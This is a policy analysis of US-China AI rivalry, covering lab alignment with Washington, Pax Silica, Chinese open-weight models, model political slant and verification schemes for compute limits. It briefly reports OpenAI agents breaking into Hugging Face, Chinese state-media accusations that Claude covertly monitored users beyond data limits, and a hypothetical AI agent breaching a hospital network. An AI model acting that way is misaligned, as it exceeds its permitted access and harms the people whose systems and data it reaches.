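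If it passes, American labs could lose a defence ministry or a tax office as a customer even if they have done nothing wrong. A lab might keep such a customer by letting a European company run its model, but that company would then hold the weights, which labs guard more closely than anything else they own.

Governments have responded more bluntly to Chinese online services. In early 2025, Italy's data-protection regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia banned it from government devices. Neither measure covered downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model, which can run without sending any data to China.

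### Pax Silica and the leaked letter

The United States would like other countries to solve their dependence by joining its supply chain. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI requires. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch in December 2025, and 25 governments had signed by August 2026. About 10 others had signed only a looser "AI Opportunity Statement", which had 35 signatories in all.

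The non-binding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, offers trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. In return, members say they will coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and will build only networks that those countries don't control. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but reports complaints that it is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Joining doesn't guarantee money. Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October, and the State Department named no projects, investors or dates, according to The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact*.

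The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, while the American order was still keeping Fable and Mythos 5 from EU citizens. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to technological sovereignty. That claim is reasonable for minerals and chips, where Europe also worries about China, but strange for AI models, since the United States, which leads the pact, had just shown that it would cut off its partners without warning.

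In July China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the American statement. Officials had written that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country couldn't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters the message was that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters, whose report The Indian Express carried as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, could not establish when the department planned to send the undated draft or whether it would change the text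 first.

Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals that Washington wants, was the only country known to have joined both groups. The letter would therefore have forced only one government to choose, and would mainly have served to discourage others from joining both. It also dealt only with membership of organisations, which companies don't need in order to use a model. A Japanese company, for example, can download a Chinese model without Japan joining any organisation.

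A lab that campaigns for an American-led coalition may gain customers inside it. The countries in Anthropic's first expansion of access to Mythos were all friendly to the United States, and members of Pax Silica might reasonably hope for similar treatment. But the lab also risks losing customers in the well over 100 countries that have joined neither side, many of which would like to buy from both.

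India used to look like a natural member of that group, but it has moved closer to Washington. In November it joined the United States, Britain, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and five others in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). They agreed to set up five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. India had reasons to want its own AI long before the June order, and in 2024 it approved a national programme worth over $1 billion.

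### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models appeal to anyone who fears that the US government could cut off access to American models, because a downloaded model can't be switched off from abroad. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, a larger share than American models, according to Fortune figures that Kumari cites. This shows wide interest, but it is weak evidence of how much the models are used, because people can download models they never use and automated systems can download the same model repeatedly.

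Price explains much of that interest. Kumari also cites data from Larridin, a company that measures AI use, showing that recent Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. If every task cost the same, a company that sent those tasks to a Chinese model and the rest to an American one would cut its bill by 60%. If the hardest quarter of its tasks made up half the original bill, it would still save 40%.

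The American companies Airbnb and DoorDash have experimented with Chinese models, as has the German manufacturer Siemens. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs say companies choose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

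The warning that models are hard to remove is plausible for a power company that has built one into its control systems, but an app that only sends questions to a model and displays the answers could probably change supplier in a week. The proposed US ban on Chinese models would resemble the European plan to exclude American cloud providers from sensitive contracts.

American companies also adopt Chinese models, which makes adoption elsewhere harder to interpret. An American company has much less reason than a Brazilian one to fear losing access to American models, so if it switches to a Chinese one, it is probably because of the price. If Brazilian companies switch at the same rate, distrust of Washington may play no part in their decision. A much faster rate in Brazil would be better evidence of distrust, though lower incomes could also explain it.

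China could make its own models less dependable for foreign users. The Indian Express reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some leading models, and von der Leyen told reporters that China had proposed export controls on model weights in October. A bank in Lisbon could keep using the version it already had, but by 2028 that version would be two years old. The Decoder quotes Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warning that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing weights, wherever they are based.

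### Whether models favour their own country

Researchers can look for national slant by putting the same questions to models from different countries. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, did this with three DeepSeek models and four American ones, in English and Chinese. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. CAISI looked only for Chinese narratives, so its test could not detect a slant toward the United States.

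Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, compared with less than 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. The Chinese models also held back more than the American ones when the questions were in English, which suggests that training on censored Chinese text doesn't fully explain the difference. But the questions were sensitive in China and not in the United States, so the results can't show how American models behave on subjects that embarrass the US government.

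*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) tested a wider range of models for slant, including models from the United States, China and France. Each model first described about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, without being asked for an opinion, and then rated how positive or negative its own descriptions were. Models from different regions judged the same people differently, and their judgements tended to match the outlook of the regions where they were built. A single model also gave different judgements in different languages.

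So American models have a slant too. The study doesn't show that anyone intended it, because developers in California can pass on their assumptions without meaning to when they choose training text and reward answers they like. It also doesn't show that the descriptions were false, since two accurate biographies of Margaret Thatcher can leave very different impressions.

Finke and Casper's method could measure the slant more directly if researchers replaced companies with countries. Suppose Chinese models scored 0.6 for favourability when discussing Chinese scandals and 0.5 for American ones, and American models scored 0.5 for both. The Chinese models might be biased towards China, or the Chinese scandals might have been milder and the American models too harsh about them. Judgements from European models would help to distinguish these explanations, although Europeans have loyalties of their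 own. Finke and Casper left out Mistral because they found only 40 news items about it.

For most buyers, slant is the smallest of the three worries. A model that sorts invoices won't be asked about Taiwan. A ministry that wants a model for schools or foreign policy advice has more reason to worry, but it can run these tests itself before it buys. A lab that wants the business could let outsiders run the tests in the customer's language and publish the results, even if the lab also works for the Pentagon.

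### Complaining and buying anyway

People who think a lab loses little abroad by taking sides can point to what governments did after June. The EU kept asking for Mythos and got it in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It also joined an American pact during the cut-off. Britain accepted credits from two American labs alongside its programme for sovereign AI. On 30 November, von der Leyen warned that relying on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", but in the same speech she called access to the most advanced models "paramount" for Europe's prosperity, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

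This is good evidence about 2026, when nobody in Europe could offer anything comparable to Mythos, but weaker evidence about later years. Large customers sign multi-year contracts and the gigafactories won't open before 2028, so a government that wanted to stop buying American models could hardly have done so yet. It would keep buying them while it paid for an alternative, as the EU and Britain are doing, though with rather little money so far.

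Sales figures could show whether trust matters. Anthropic is now a listed company, and American accounting rules require it to report foreign and domestic revenue separately. Analysts could compare its growth at home and abroad before and after June, and do the same for Google, whose models stayed available. Suppose that in the following half-year Anthropic's sales grew by 30% in America and 20% abroad, while Google's grew by 27% and 25%. The gap between domestic and foreign growth would be 10 points for Anthropic and 2 for Google, so about 8 points would need another explanation. American customers lost Fable for the same 19 days, so the inconvenience alone couldn't account for the difference.

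That comparison would measure the damage from being an American lab that Washington had singled out. To find out how much foreign business a lab loses by taking sides, analysts would need contracts for which American labs competed with each other, and would have to check whether foreign buyers avoided the labs that talked most about winning. Public tenders would be the best source, particularly if governments published how they scored each bid. If a ministry in Jakarta paid 10% more for a model it could run on its own servers, the premium would reflect its fear of Washington. Analysts could attribute the premium to a lab's politics if the ministry were choosing between two American labs and paid more for the less patriotic one.

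## Whether labs that take sides make agreement with China harder

If labs that took sides kept the United States and China from agreeing on limits to dangerous AI, the harm would be much greater than the modest loss of some foreign customers. Anthropic expects taking sides to make agreement more likely, because it thinks China will bargain more seriously with a stronger opponent. Its critics think open hostility from leading labs destroys the trust that an agreement needs.

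Both could be right, because strength and trust affect different parts of China's decision. Suppose Washington offers Beijing a mutual limit on training new models. To Beijing, a limit that America keeps is worth 10, a limit that America secretly breaks is worth 0, and no agreement is worth 6. If Beijing sees a 70% chance that America will keep its word, the offer is worth 7, more than the 6 from no agreement, so Beijing accepts.

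Now suppose American labs win tighter chip controls by calling China a mortal danger. The controls lower the value to China of having no agreement from 6 to 4. If the hostility also cuts Beijing's trust to 0.5, the offer is worth 5 and Beijing still accepts. If it cuts trust to 0.3, the offer is worth 3 and Beijing refuses. The dispute is about whether the controls lower the value of refusing more than the hostility lowers the value of the offer.

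### Reactions in China

Anthropic published its 2028 paper on 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed". It complained that Anthropic had asked for tougher measures instead of dialogue, and that the company wanted to weaken cheaper competitors. Many Americans share the second complaint, but the first isn't quite fair, since the paper supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety.

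In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui noted that Amodei's June policy essay proposed banning fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. They argued that a rule meant to protect humanity would apply everywhere. They also suspected him of taking a hard line on China to repair relations with the Trump administration. The Commerce Department still cut off Anthropic's foreign users the day after the essay appeared.

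Two days after the September pacing essay, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI. He named no company, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports a milder statement from him the next day, that China took AI's risks seriously and the world should promptly strengthen safeguards against losing control of it.

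State newspapers were harsher. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily described it as part of a coordinated attempt to blunt China's progress but supported the planned safety talks between the two governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. These newspapers are better evidence of what the Communist Party wants foreigners to hear than of what its negotiators would accept.

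Chinese experts also criticised Amodei, though some of their criticism reached the public through the same newspapers. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Amodei would presumably answer that the lead is what would persuade China to cooperate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Amodei wanted to protect his company's competitive advantage.

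Xiao was more constructive in an article of her own, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), published nine days before the essay. She argues that official talks need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet and to stop treating every AI development as a move in a contest. She also points out that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Her article is good evidence that Chinese experts think talk of an AI race does harm, but she first asks for a break from sanctions and technology restrictions, which only governments can impose.

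The distrust has reached some of the people who build Chinese models. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his personal blog that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the post went viral in China. But Liu said he joined what he called a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and a more polite essay from Amodei wouldn't have changed that.

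A more polite essay might not have persuaded Gao Wen either. Gao, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected the calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), he said "development is paramount" and argued that China should not hold AI back because of "one concern or another".

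### What the two governments agreed

On 19 May 2026, five days after Anthropic's paper, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to restart official AI talks, which had not been held since May 2024 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry gave no agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an analysis by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

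The two sides may want different things from such talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that in the earlier talks, China used AI as one way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks. The Americans treated AI as a matter of national security and technology policy. If China still sees the talks this way, it has a reason to continue them even when an American company annoys it.

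In late August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a post called "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The post said the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion could begin. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account often signals official thinking.

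Trump and Xi met in Washington four weeks later and agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI". According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for example, who would contact whom if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network.

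The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

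| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | In writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments | A promise to talk, with no agenda |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, meeting next "by November", and an incident channel | The same, meeting next "in November" | Both promises, without details |
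| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control" | Nothing on military decisions |

Xi had already called for keeping AI "always under human control" in Shanghai in July and, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), at the White House in September. China's phrase in November was therefore not a new concession.

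### Whether the labs had any visible effect

Anthropic's May paper is a weak test of the critics' claim, because Trump was already in Beijing when it appeared. The September essay is a better test, because China's foreign ministry and state newspapers attacked it less than two weeks before the summit. Xi still agreed to the dialogue and the channel, so a lab's open hostility did not stop China from talking. But Beijing gave up very little, since neither promise limits what China may build. Hostility might matter much more if Washington asked China to admit inspectors.

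The August post is the clearest sign that the labs affected the diplomacy at all. It accused Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on users' data, and blamed Washington for failing to police its companies. Bloomberg also reports that Chinese officials feared an attack using Anthropic's Mythos model and asked why the company denied China access to it for normal purposes. Those complaints are about what Anthropic does, so more polite language would not have addressed them. The United States had no binding federal audit rules for AI when the presidents met. Beijing may have dropped its condition or may be saving it for more serious talks.

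People who believe in bargaining from strength can also point to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. In May a Chinese foreign-policy think tank, CICIR, cited it as an example of why countries had to manage AI's risks together, according to Concordia AI. A powerful American model may therefore have made Beijing more eager to talk. But Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called for official talks in January, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in February.

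Trump's remarks after the September summit are harder to reconcile with this side's argument. A lead can give the United States leverage, but it can also convince a president that he doesn't need an agreement. Trump put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him refusing to put "on brakes".

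### How hostile descriptions affect the public

A lab's language could also affect American voters. Negative descriptions of adversaries make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats, according to a study that the policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci cites in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to Singapore's Straits Times. Falcucci points out that the study covered the public and not the leaders who make decisions.

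The letter doesn't name the study or describe its design, so its finding deserves little weight here. The finding would be relevant if the study measured a large effect among Americans who had read about China and AI, but not if it measured a small effect among people who had read about an imaginary country. An experiment can also exaggerate the effect of a single message, because most voters have heard about China for decades and will never read an essay by Amodei.

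Public opinion would matter most if the US and China negotiated a treaty, because a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. The September agreements did not need a Senate vote. Falcucci suggests that labs could describe the danger as one both countries face, which would have almost no downside for them even if the effect turned out to be small.

### A joint US-China lab

If trust is scarce, the two countries could try to design an agreement that needs less of it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, start by rejecting disarmament. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and wealth it might bring. Unlike with missiles, though, the leading country can give its rival a copy of a model and still have the original. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate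 the other.

A promise to share would not be enough, since either country could hand over its second-best model and hide the best one. So Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading lab from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint lab called "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, so that no other lab could keep up. It would train one model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power that runs the models.

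The main objection is that either government could still copy OpenSeek's latest model into a secret laboratory and improve it there, with help from former OpenSeek staff. Goldstein and Salib could answer that a secret project would struggle to beat the lab with the most chips. But each government would still have to know where the other's chips were, which would require inspectors.

The equal split would also require the United States to give up much of its computing power. If it has nine times as much as China, as Parrack estimates, it would have to hand over four-ninths, or 44%. Trump has said that he is "not looking to open it up", and a company like Anthropic, which refuses to sell to Chinese-owned firms, is unlikely to merge with one.

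### Verified limits

Inspectors could instead check that both countries were keeping to a limit, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train any one model. Each government would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips in them. The chips could also keep a hard-to-falsify record of their work, which inspectors would compare with what the owner had declared.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a company secretly used 1% of the chips at a declared site for a forbidden training run. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of catching the company, because the chance of missing every chip used for that run would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

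The main objection to verified limits is that this calculation is useless for undeclared sites. A government could split the forbidden work among many data centres too small for satellites to detect.

Chip controls may make agreement with China harder. In a footnote to ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation, especially if checks built into chips prove useful. One likely reason is that a Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips can't declare them without admitting they were smuggled. Another is that a company that can't buy American chips will use Huawei's, and American inspectors would have less reason to trust the records kept by those chips.

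Anthropic could reply that a country with few chips has few to hide, and Ding accepts that chip controls might still be worthwhile. But if he is right about how much the controls would damage a future agreement, a lab does more damage by lobbying for them than by calling China "authoritarian".

### The missile treaty of 1987

Rivals can reach agreements even when their arms makers openly take sides, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. That November, new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons. They returned in 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to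 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

American arms makers sold missiles to the US government and its allies but never to the Soviet Union, and the Soviet threat was their best argument for selling more. Even so, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of the Hercules factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. Both teams could stay for up to 13 years.

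Both sides of today's dispute can cite this treaty. The missiles that America sent to Europe gave Moscow a reason to bargain, which fits Anthropic's argument. But sending them stopped the talks for more than a year, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev took power and got to know Reagan. Goldstein and Salib recount that on a walk in Geneva in 1985, Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they would.

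Missiles were easier to give up than AI would be, because they had no civilian use and inspectors could count them. Their makers also had much less freedom than today's labs. The missile maker Hercules could not decide by itself to develop a new nuclear missile, so Moscow needed to trust only the American government, whereas a frontier lab can train new models with private money whenever it likes. Beijing would therefore want to know that an agreement bound Anthropic and OpenAI as well as the Pentagon, which may be why Yuyuantantian asked about audit rules for American companies.

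If the United States and China reached an agreement, Congress could pass a law requiring the labs to follow it and admit inspectors. The labs would then have to comply, whatever their chief executives had written about China.
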